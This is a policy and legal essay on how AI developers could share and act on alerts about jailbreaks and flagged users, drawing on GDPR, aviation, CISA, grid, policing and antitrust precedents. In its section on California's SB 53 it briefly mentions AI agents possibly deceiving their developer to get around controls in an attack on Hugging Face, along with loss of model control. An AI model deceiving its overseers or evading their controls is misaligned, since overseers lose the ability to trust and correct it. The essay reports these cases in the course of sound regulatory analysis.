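### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

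A German lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied negative information. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method, but treated the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A company that only sends flags might similarly argue that the companies receiving them make the decisions.

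In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a "decision", OQ would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, and the company that calculated the score wouldn't have to explain it.

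Suppose A's classifier gives the man in the example a 93% chance of being malicious. A sends that score to B, and B suspends everyone who scores above 90%. If the ruling extends to such scores, A has made an automated decision about one of B's customers. Calling the score "information only" wouldn't help A if B almost always follows it, and banks' treatment of MATCH shows how easily that can happen.

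It is less clear whether the suspension affects him significantly enough. Losing one chatbot probably doesn't, since he can use another, but losing every leading model within a day might, particularly if he earns his living with them. So the more developers copy a ban, the more likely Article 22 is to apply to it.

A's flag might fall outside Article 22 if A's staff review it, provided they have real power to reject the classifier's result and don't just approve whatever it produces. It would still be uncertain whether Article 22 applied to B if B's software then closed the man's account without anyone at B reviewing it. B could argue that a human at A had made the judgement, while the man could reply that nobody had judged his account with B. The SCHUFA case was about credit scores, so a court would have to settle this separately.

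### Minimum protections for a flagged user

A shared flag should have to meet an evidence standard close to that of Cifas. The developer sending it should state what the user did, attach the relevant records and confirm that a member of staff has read them, because most raw classifier flags are false when real offenders are rare. The recipient should then find evidence on its own service, or a second independent match, before it closes an account. If the sender reports that a user is growing a dangerous virus, the recipient could block that user's access to biology help for two or three days while it investigates. The user could still use the model to write emails, and the block would lapse unless a review confirmed it.

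The developer should also tell the user who sent the flag and what the sender alleges. Cifas and MATCH are poor models for this because people often discover an entry only when a bank turns them away. A developer may need to delay the notice if the police are investigating or if the notice would reveal how to evade detection, but the delay should have an end date. The notice also has to reach people who have lost their accounts, and Mark's case shows why an email to the closed account isn't enough.

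An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can order both A and B to correct their records. The Financial Ombudsman Service does this for Cifas markers filed by banks, but AI users have no equivalent, and only A can reconsider its ban. The reviewer would need to see context that isn't in the logs, such as a letter from the hospital that had hired the man to test its network.

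Flags should expire too. Cifas keeps records for six years and MATCH for five, which seems long for a suspicion about an email address that may pass to someone else. A year would probably be enough, unless A renews the flag with new evidence. B's copy should expire when A's does. On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency may not keep records of discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register from which it copied them.

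Finally, A should keep a list of everyone who received a flag and send them all a correction if it turns out to be wrong. There could be many corrections to send. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day, compared with 1,700 in the previous six months. Around 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, so a wave of extra appeals doesn't explain the increase. If A had shared all 42,000 of those bans with five developers, it would have had to send 210,000 corrections, and each recipient would have had to find and reopen the accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announces plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, which would mean sending each correction to more recipients.

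## Binding and non-binding alerts in aviation, cybersecurity, electricity and policing

Banks that find a customer on Cifas or MATCH decide for themselves what to do. Airlines, government agencies, power companies and police forces also receive alerts they can choose how to handle, but they have a legal duty to act on some others. Their experience gives some idea of what such a duty would achieve among AI developers, and how it could go wrong.

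### Airworthiness directives

When an aircraft has a dangerous fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders everyone who flies that type to inspect it, repair it or limit its use. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds a product unsafe and concludes that others sharing its type design probably have the same problem or will come to have it. An operator who ignores a directive breaks the law each time they fly the aircraft.

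The term "type design" defines which products count as similar, which the coordinated pausing scheme did not do. A regulator approves the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it, so there is a record of which aircraft share that design. AI models have no such register. A directive about a Boeing aircraft also doesn't apply to Airbus. It binds operators of the faulty product, whereas coordinated pausing would bind competitors of the company that made it.

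According to GPO, the US government's publisher, directives follow the government's ordinary rulemaking procedures, so the FAA normally has to propose one publicly and take comments. In an emergency, it can skip the comments and write to operators directly. Each directive sets its own deadline, but an operator can use a different repair or a later date if the responsible FAA manager approves it first. The duty to comply ends for one aircraft when the operator has done all the required work, and for the whole type when the FAA withdraws or replaces the directive.

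Allowing a different repair would also suit AI developers. One objection to automatic action was that B knows its own model better than A does. If B could show that its own classifier stopped the jailbreak A reported, B could use the classifier instead of the prescribed block.

Aviation also has non-binding alerts. The FAA issues Special Airworthiness Information Bulletins, which give advice on problems that don't justify an order, and offers email notice of them on its *Airworthiness Directives* page. Manufacturers issue service bulletins, which private owners in the United States can generally ignore, even if the manufacturer calls them "mandatory". A service bulletin becomes binding when the FAA includes it in a directive, and the FAA may change the instructions first. A developer's alert could become binding in the same way. The developer would describe the flaw and suggest a repair,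 and a public authority would decide whether all developers had to make it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The flight software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November about how pilots should respond. The next day the FAA turned much of this advice into an emergency airworthiness directive, which gave airlines three days to add the procedure to their flight manuals.

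The order was quick and clear, but it covered only what pilots should do when the software went wrong. Boeing still had to fix the software. An FAA analysis in December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the new procedure to reduce the risk enough in the meantime.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The pilots had cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the procedure prescribed. They then couldn't move the tail surface by hand and switched the power back on. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed to the crash.

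Regulators took three days to ground the aircraft around most of the world:

| Date | Regulators that grounded or banned it | Position of the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia | The aircraft was still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the UK, the EU and others | The evidence gave no reason to ground it |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | New satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents |

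China had more 737 MAXs than any other country, so it had a lot to lose from a false alarm. It acted because two new aircraft of this type had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. The FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. In the earlier formula's terms, China acted on a lower p because L was so large. No 737 MAX crashed in the two days between their decisions, but China's choice looks better in hindsight.

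The FAA had approved the design and knew it better than any other regulator, but it was among the last to act. It had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, so it had its past decisions to defend. Other regulators had no duty to wait for the FAA, so they could overrule it within their own airspace. A binding rule for AI should leave developers the same freedom, so that B can restrict its model before the authority orders it to.

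The regulators also lifted their bans separately. The FAA did so in November 2020, after 20 months, on condition that airlines installed new software, changed some wiring and gave pilots new training. The EU followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights on the aircraft in January 2023.

### CISA's directives and advisories

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories that anyone may ignore and directives that civilian federal agencies must follow. Federal law requires them to comply, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive now in force. It exempts national security systems and relies partly on CISA's public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

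*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) gives three conditions for adding a flaw to the catalogue. The flaw must have an official identification number, attackers must have tried to exploit it, and a remedy must be available. A failed attack counts, but demonstration code or scanning for the flaw doesn't. The third condition would rule out many jailbreaks, since developers often have no lasting repair for them. To include them, an AI catalogue would need to accept a temporary block as a remedy.

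CISA issued the current directive on 10 June 2026. Its predecessor generally gave agencies two weeks to repair newer flaws in the catalogue and six months for older ones, although Edwards found that CISA mostly set three weeks from 2022 onwards. Under the new directive the deadline depends on four questions. Can outsiders reach the affected system? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would the attacker gain total or only partial control? Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by a security company, gives examples for each deadline:

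| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a search for intruders | The flaw is in the catalogue, outsiders can reach the system, and an automated attack would give total control |
| Three days | The same, but the flaw isn't in the catalogue yet |
| 14 days | The flaw is in the catalogue, but the system is internal, and an attack needs manual work and gives partial control |
| 60 days | The system is internal, and an automated attack would give partial control |
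| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Published summaries disagree about which flaws get the three-day deadline. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, a flaw qualifies if it meets any three of the four risk factors. Tenable thinks a flaw in the catalogue qualifies if it gives an attacker total control. Either way, few flaws should qualify. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet all the deadlines.

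CISA answers three of the questions for every flaw, and the agency answers only the one about its own system. This division of work would suit AI alerts better than a single severity grade. For a jailbreak, an outside grader could judge how dangerous the technique is, and B could report whether its model has tools that could turn its answers into actions.

Agencies also get more time to repair a system if they disconnect it from the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An AI developer could similarly switch off a risky tool at once and take longer over the permanent repair. For the most urgent flaws, according to the same account, CISA recommends that agencies identify affected systems within two hours, save evidence and install patches within a day, and finish a report on possible intrusions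 within three days.

In *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), the most important detail is that the clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or when the agency records the flaw on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. A duty like this would normally tempt an agency to stop looking for flaws, but agencies' scanning tools report to a central dashboard, so CISA can see if an agency looks less. Nobody outside an AI company receives a comparable record of its test results, although evaluators working inside the company could provide part of one.

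### Two examples from the autumn of 2026

On 21 October CISA urged every organisation to immediately patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language that up to 70% of websites use. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, CISA also advised those who couldn't patch to take their PHP systems offline. This advice was not binding, but after the flaws entered the catalogue on 26 October, federal agencies were required to repair them and look for intruders by 29 October.

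The binding order therefore came five days after the advice. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had counted thousands of attempted attacks before the flaws were public and millions soon afterwards. An agency that waited for the order before acting would have been exposed during the worst of these attempts. But MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that on 23 October CrowdStrike had still seen no attack succeed. The two kinds of alert worked reasonably well together, because CISA could warn everyone early without first deciding whether the evidence justified an order.

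Days later CISA added two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to the catalogue. Attackers had used both in the same campaign, but agencies had until 2 November to repair one and until 13 November to repair the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Repairing one flaw may be enough to stop such an attack, but a rule that grades each flaw separately can easily miss what several of them do together. The draft jailbreak scale lets graders raise a level for combinations for this reason.

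CISA can also remove a flaw from the catalogue. In May 2022 it temporarily removed a Windows flaw because Microsoft's patch could cause login failures when installed on certain servers. Agencies would otherwise have been legally required to install the patch on those servers. CISA put the flaw back in July with new instructions.

### Whether bound organisations repair flaws faster

Edwards, of the security company Bitsight, made the most useful comparison. He used scans of 1.4 million organisations in 2023 to estimate how many met CISA's repair deadlines, which bind only federal agencies. In relative terms, the agencies repaired 63% more of the catalogued flaws on time than other organisations did, and the average difference was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies repaired 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%.

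The duty probably explains some of this difference, but the study can't show how much, because CISA didn't choose at random whom to bind. Large organisations repaired flaws faster in the same data, and many federal agencies are large. Other organisations may have had sensible deadlines of their own. The scans covered only 195 of the catalogue's flaws, all visible from the internet, and Bitsight sells security ratings. Government bodies as a whole, including state and local ones that the directives don't bind, were slow to make repairs, which counts against the idea that governments are simply more careful.

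Listing a flaw in the catalogue may have sped up repairs even where nobody had a duty to act. Across all organisations, half of the detections of catalogued flaws were gone after about 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the rest. Among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference, while critical flaws in the catalogue were still repaired 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws. Some of that gap must exist because people hurry to repair a flaw that criminals are using, whether or not CISA lists it.

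Earlier evidence for binding directives is weaker. In FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*, CISA's director credited one of the first directives with that reduction in patching time, but he had no comparison group. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks* reports that agencies repaired about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within 30 days under a 2015 directive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, concluded in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) that directives had often been effective, but agencies didn't always finish on time and officials didn't consistently check. In one case, agencies had 45 days to update certain devices, but only half had done so after six months, according to Smart Cities Dive, partly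 because some equipment was too old to update and needed replacing.

A legal duty to act on alerts doesn't give organisations more staff to do it. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They fixed the flaws they got to about as quickly as before, but had 78% more to deal with. AI developers would have the same problem if the number of binding alerts grew faster than their safety teams.

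The current directive's predecessor also had no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. If the duty caused most of the 15-point difference, it did so through reporting and official pressure alone. This is encouraging for an agreement among AI developers, which might have only weak penalties at first.

CISA's deadlines are beginning to reach private companies too. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may take them as the standard for every organisation. Banks' treatment of MATCH suggests this could happen.

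### NERC alerts and the duty to reply

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid under the supervision of government regulators. It also sends alerts when it finds a risk that the standards don't yet deal with. Its rules define three levels:

| Level | What the company must answer | What it must do |
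|---|---|---|
| 1, Industry Advisory | Nothing | Nothing; the alert is for information |
| 2, Recommendation | Acknowledge the alert and report its response by a set date | Consider the recommended steps |
| 3, Essential Action | The same | Evaluate steps that NERC considers essential and take appropriate action |

NERC's board must approve a Level 3 alert before it goes out. Even then, the alert doesn't have the force of a reliability standard. NERC has told power companies that it won't penalise them for failing to carry out a recommendation, but they must still respond to it.

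In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert about solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. Some had unexpectedly cut their output after faults elsewhere on the network. Companies had about a week to acknowledge the alert and about three months to report on steps such as correcting equipment settings and improving the computer models that grid planners use. NERC had already sent Level 2 alerts about these problems in 2023 and 2024. Companies had to reply to those too, and their answers showed that the problems were widespread, which gave NERC much of its evidence for moving to Level 3.

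An alert like this doesn't have to be formally lifted, because it doesn't switch anything off. A company's duty ends once it has responded to the alert, and a mandatory standard may later replace the alert.

AI developers could adopt a duty to reply to alerts much more easily than a duty to act on them automatically. If developer A shared a jailbreak, developer B would have to acknowledge it within a day. Within a week, B would have to report how many of A's prompts worked on its own model and what it changed, or why it changed nothing. B would keep control of its product, and A would have little added reason to withhold alerts.

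The invented figures from earlier illustrate how a duty to reply could beat both alternatives. Under the voluntary scheme, 48 of 100 dangers got a proper response. Suppose the duty raises the proportion of alerts handled well from 60% to 75%, while the number of dangers shared falls from 80 to 76. Then 57 dangers get a proper response, and an automatic rule does better only if developers still share more than 57.

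B can meet the duty to answer by replying "reviewed, no action needed" after a two-minute look. Asking for test results makes this harder, particularly if an outside tester repeats a few of them. The duty would also be too slow for a jailbreak that somebody is already using to attack a power grid. It works less well for flags about users, because B's answer would tell a competitor whether the flagged user is B's customer.

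### Interpol red notices

Interpol publishes a red notice to ask police worldwide to find a person and provisionally arrest them until a country can seek their extradition. A member country or an international court must request the notice and must already have an arrest warrant or a court decision. The crime must be fairly serious. Someone wanted for trial, for example, must face a possible sentence of at least two years.

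Interpol's red notices are non-binding because Interpol can't order an arrest. Each of its 196 member countries decides under its own law what legal effect a notice has. Some treat it as enough for a provisional arrest, while police in the United States need a separate warrant.

Governments have used Interpol red notices against critics and refugees. Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer, fled Bahrain and received refugee status in Australia. In November 2018 he flew to Thailand for his honeymoon. Interpol had published a red notice for him at Bahrain's request, although its policy forbids notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. Nobody had told the Australian police that he was a refugee, so they told Thailand he was coming. Thai officers arrested him at the airport.

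Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him until 11 February 2019, about 11 weeks after his arrest. By then Bahrain had asked for his extradition directly. Neither of the two countries whose officials acted on the notice had a duty to do so, and the officials didn't check the fact that made it invalid. Cancelling the notice did not undo what others had done because of it. The same problem would arise if A withdrew a flag after B and C had closed the man's accounts.

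Interpol's constitution forbids it from taking part in political, military, religious or racial matters, and a special team checks requests for notices before Interpol publishes them. A person can also complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, whose decisions bind Interpol. The Commission has up to nine months to decide on a deletion request. Most red notices aren't public, so some people first learn of theirs when a border officer stops them. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how many notices are abusive.

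### Schengen arrest alerts

Police in most European countries also share the Schengen Information System, in which arrest alerts have much greater force. Within the EU, a country enters an arrest alert after a judicial authority has issued a European arrest warrant, and the alert has the same legal effect as the warrant. If police in another member state find the person, they must arrest him. The arrest is therefore close to automatic, but a court in that state reviews the case before deciding whether to hand him over, normally within 60 days if he objects.

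A country can opt out of a particular alert by having it marked so that its police don't make the arrest. For European arrest warrants, EU Regulation 2018/1862 generally allows this only if the country's own judicial authority has refused to execute the warrant or would obviously have to refuse. The alert still applies everywhere else, and the country that opted out must treat it as a request to report where the person is.

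Only the country that entered an alert can change or delete it. It must delete the alert once the person has been handed over or the warrant no longer stands, and it must review within five years whether it still needs the alert. The person can ask a court in any participating country to correct the alert, and the other countries must respect the court's final ruling. Mark had none of these protections when he couldn't persuade Google to accept a police report that cleared him.

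A similar right to opt out would answer some objections to automatic action on models. B would immediately block the jailbreak A reported, but could lift the block if an outside tester agreed that the prompts did not work on B's model. B would then report the result to A, and C would keep its block.

The arrest itself is a poor model for flags about users. European police can act on another country's alert because a judicial authority backs the warrant and the countries have agreed on common procedures. When developer A flags a customer to developer B, the evidence comes from A's own staff. A competes with B, and its staff may never have heard the customer's side.

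### What the binding systems share

| Alert | Issuer | Evidence needed | Recipient's duty | Deadline | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | FAA | Unsafe condition, likely in others of the same design | Do the stated work or an approved alternative | Set in each directive | The operator does the work, or the FAA withdraws the directive |
| Information or service bulletin | FAA or manufacturer | A problem that has not led to an order | Usually none | None that binds | The issuer updates or withdraws it |
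| CISA directive | CISA | Exploitation and three other risk factors | Repair, and sometimes look for intruders | Three days to the next upgrade | The agency makes the repair, or CISA removes the flaw |
| CISA advisory | CISA | A credible threat | None | None that binds | CISA updates it |
| NERC Level 2 or 3 | NERC | A risk to the grid | Acknowledge, consider and report | Set in each alert | The company reports, or a standard replaces the alert |
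| Red notice | Interpol, on request | A warrant or court decision | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Interpol deletes it |
| Schengen arrest alert | A participating country | A European arrest warrant, within the EU | Arrest, unless the country has opted out | When police find the person | The issuing country deletes it |
| Frontier Model Forum alert | A member company | No public standard | No public duty to act | None made public | No public procedure |

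The FAA, CISA and the countries in the Schengen system are all public authorities that issue alerts. A company may discover the danger, as Boeing did and as security firms often do, but its report doesn't bind anyone, including its competitors, until a public authority adopts it. The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble acting as that authority because it belongs to the companies that its alerts would restrict. The Commerce Department did act as the authority in the Fable case, but it used export controls, which Congress didn't design for jailbreaks.

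Recipients in binding systems can also read the trigger beforehand. An airline knows what the FAA must find before issuing a directive, and an agency knows which four questions determine its deadline. Anthropic couldn't have known what would lead to Fable's suspension, because Lutnick's letter gave no basis for it. The draft jailbreak scale could become part of a trigger once developers attach actions to its levels. They would also need shared ID numbers for jailbreaks, like those for software flaws, so B could tell whether a new alert was about something it had already fixed.

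Finally, each binding system has a way to end or challenge the action it requires. The FAA listed the changes that would return the 737 MAX to service, CISA removed an entry when the patch caused harm, and a person listed in the Schengen system can go to court. Fable's suspension applied "until further notice", with no published conditions for ending it. Developers could agree among themselves on what triggers action, how to end or challenge it, and a duty to reply, well before any public authority is ready to issue the alerts.

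## What the law requires of AI developers and what it forbids them to agree

Several laws require developers to report incidents to a government, but none appears to require one developer to act on another's alert. If developers agreed among themselves on rules for automatic action, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell, which is among the agreements American competition law treats most harshly.

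### What developers must report, and to whom

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Must other developers act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
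| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

The EU rule covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Code of Practice that sets the deadlines is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must update their first report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. Signatories must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents.

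Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control, according to the office of its co-author, Representative Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews.

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents'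 behaviour met the deception criterion, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

Developers don't receive copies of one another's reports under these laws. California keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised, combined summaries once a year from 2027. If A lost control of a model in March, B might read about it the following January, with A's name removed.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

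The European Commission collects reports, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

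The Act creates a panel of independent scientists who can start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate. Before requiring anything of the developer, it may hold talks with them and make any promises they offer legally binding.

This is the closest existing route from one developer's alert to a binding order on another. A would tell the panel about the jailbreak, the panel would alert the AI Office, and the Commission would test B's model and require B to fix it. A manufacturer's service bulletin becomes an airworthiness directive in a similar way. But the Act doesn't oblige the panel to pass on A's warning or the Commission to act on it, and it sets no deadline for either. The process would suit a weakness that takes months to repair much better than an exploit that criminals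 are using this week.

### The US clearinghouse and pending bills

American federal policy remains mostly voluntary. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the executive order of 2 June asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also directs several agencies to work with the industry and critical infrastructure operators to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The White House announced this clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

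Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI discovers, which are a different problem from a jailbreak of A's own model. If A's model found a flaw in a program that hospitals use, Gold Eagle could help coordinate the response. CISA might later add the flaw to its catalogue, and federal agencies would then have to repair it, but B would still have no duty to stop its own model from exploiting it.

Congress is considering several stronger proposals. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, perhaps without her Republican co-author. Her party won both chambers in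 November, which may help her next year. A kill switch would make it easier for developers to obey a shutdown order, but Congress would still have to decide whose alerts could lead to such an order.

### Whether any of these laws makes an alert binding

If developer A alerts developer B to a jailbreak, B can log the alert and do nothing without breaking the incident-reporting rules in Europe, California or New York. Illinois's SB 315 could be an exception, but it seems unlikely to require developers to act on a competitor's alert, since Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws.

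The alert could still change B's legal position. It might lead B to search its records and discover an incident of its own, which California law would require B to report within 15 days. And if B ignores the alert and somebody uses its model to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers will use the alert to show that B knew about the danger. B doesn't have to restrict anything in either case, but its lawyers have a reason to insist on a proper review.

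No law makes alerts binding on developers today, but California's SB 53 gives a developer a way to bind itself to act on them. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. B could write in its framework that it will block any jailbreak that an outside grader rates as critical. If B then ignored such a rating, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

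B would be safest making that promise alone. If A, B and C all agreed to put the same clause in their frameworks, that agreement would effectively be a contract, and competition law would apply to it.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts sort agreements into two groups.

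Some agreements are illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. In these cases, a court asks only whether the companies made the agreement, not why they made it or how it affected prices. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, the companies may answer that it also helped competition, and the court weighs the two. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of rule often decides the outcome.

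If A, B and C agree to take their models off the market whenever one of them fails a test, they have agreed to produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. The case itself is a little more encouraging. The Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football imposed by the NCAA, the college sports association, because teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist. The NCAA still lost, and AI companies would have a harder time making the same argument, since each can sell a model without the others' cooperation.

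Section 1 applies only to agreements. If B reads A's alert and decides by itself to withdraw a model, it has not made an agreement, even if C does the same an hour later. But a court can infer an agreement from circumstances, and if B had written "we'll stop if you do" in an email, the plaintiff would have strong evidence of one.

### How the risk rises with commitment

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to the versions of coordinated pausing:

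| Arrangement | Agreement among developers | Risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | None | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pause | Indirect | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Direct | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
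| A statute orders the pause | None | The problem largely disappears |

To make a pause work, the companies need a clear trigger, a duty to notify, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. But a written contract with all of these terms would give a plaintiff excellent evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

Separate contracts with an auditor may not protect developers from a finding that they conspired with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter of demands to eight film distributors. The letter named all eight, so each could see that the others had received it, and nearly all of them went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to show a conspiracy among the distributors. If an auditor tells B, C and D to pause, and each understands that all three will, that could create the same kind of evidence.

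Felstead writes about pauses in development, but most alerts call for much less. An agreement to block one set of attack prompts leaves the product on sale and looks more like a safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. An agreement to test each other's jailbreaks and reply within a week restricts almost nothing. Its main risk is that engineers will mention prices or launch dates while discussing a flaw. A contract that copied the duty to reply that NERC imposes on power companies would therefore be much safer legally than one that required automatic withdrawal.

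OpenAI has already made a public promise that may raise the problem. Its charter, discussed in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise to stop competing is unilateral, but the other company would have to accept OpenAI's help, and at that point the two might have an unlawful agreement. OpenAI has never defined the terms well enough for anyone to say when this would happen.

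### Private blacklists

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) closely fits the distillation dispute. The Guild's members designed expensive dresses, and other manufacturers sold cheaper copies. The Guild called this theft, and its members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. It sent inspectors into shops, ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who sold to a shop on its blacklist. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop these practices, and held that the members couldn't use a boycott to stop copying even if copying was illegal.

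AI developers also accuse other companies of copying their products. Each developer may close the accounts of suspected distillers, and telling the others what to look for is probably lawful too. But if developers agree not to serve any company that one of them has accused, their arrangement closely resembles the Guild's. They could reply that copied models lose their safeguards and, unlike copied dresses, can endanger people.

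*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned Harold Silver, who ran two securities firms in Dallas that weren't members of the Exchange but traded through private wires to firms that were. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him without giving him notice, and it refused to tell him why. The Court accepted that the Exchange's legal duty to supervise its members could justify some collective action, but ruled that the Exchange should first have told Silver what he was accused of and heard his answer.

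A developer that depends on rented computing power is in a similar position to Silver. One suggestion for enforcing a pause was to have cloud providers cut off companies that break it. If the providers agreed to do this because of an alert, without telling the developer what it had supposedly done, Silver's case would be an obvious precedent.

A fair hearing might not protect them, though. The Court required fair procedure of the Exchange as a condition of the freedom from antitrust law that a statute implied. AI developers have no such statute. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) the Court held that without one, the lack of a hearing doesn't determine whether a group has broken antitrust law. It also limited the per se rule for boycotts, mainly to groups with market power or control over something competitors need. The leading AI companies acting together might well be such a group.

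These cases protect businesses better than individuals. The man A flagged for attacking hospital networks competes with nobody, and losing his account barely affects the market. Data-protection law would protect him better.

### Safety as a defence

The companies would naturally say that they restricted their models to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

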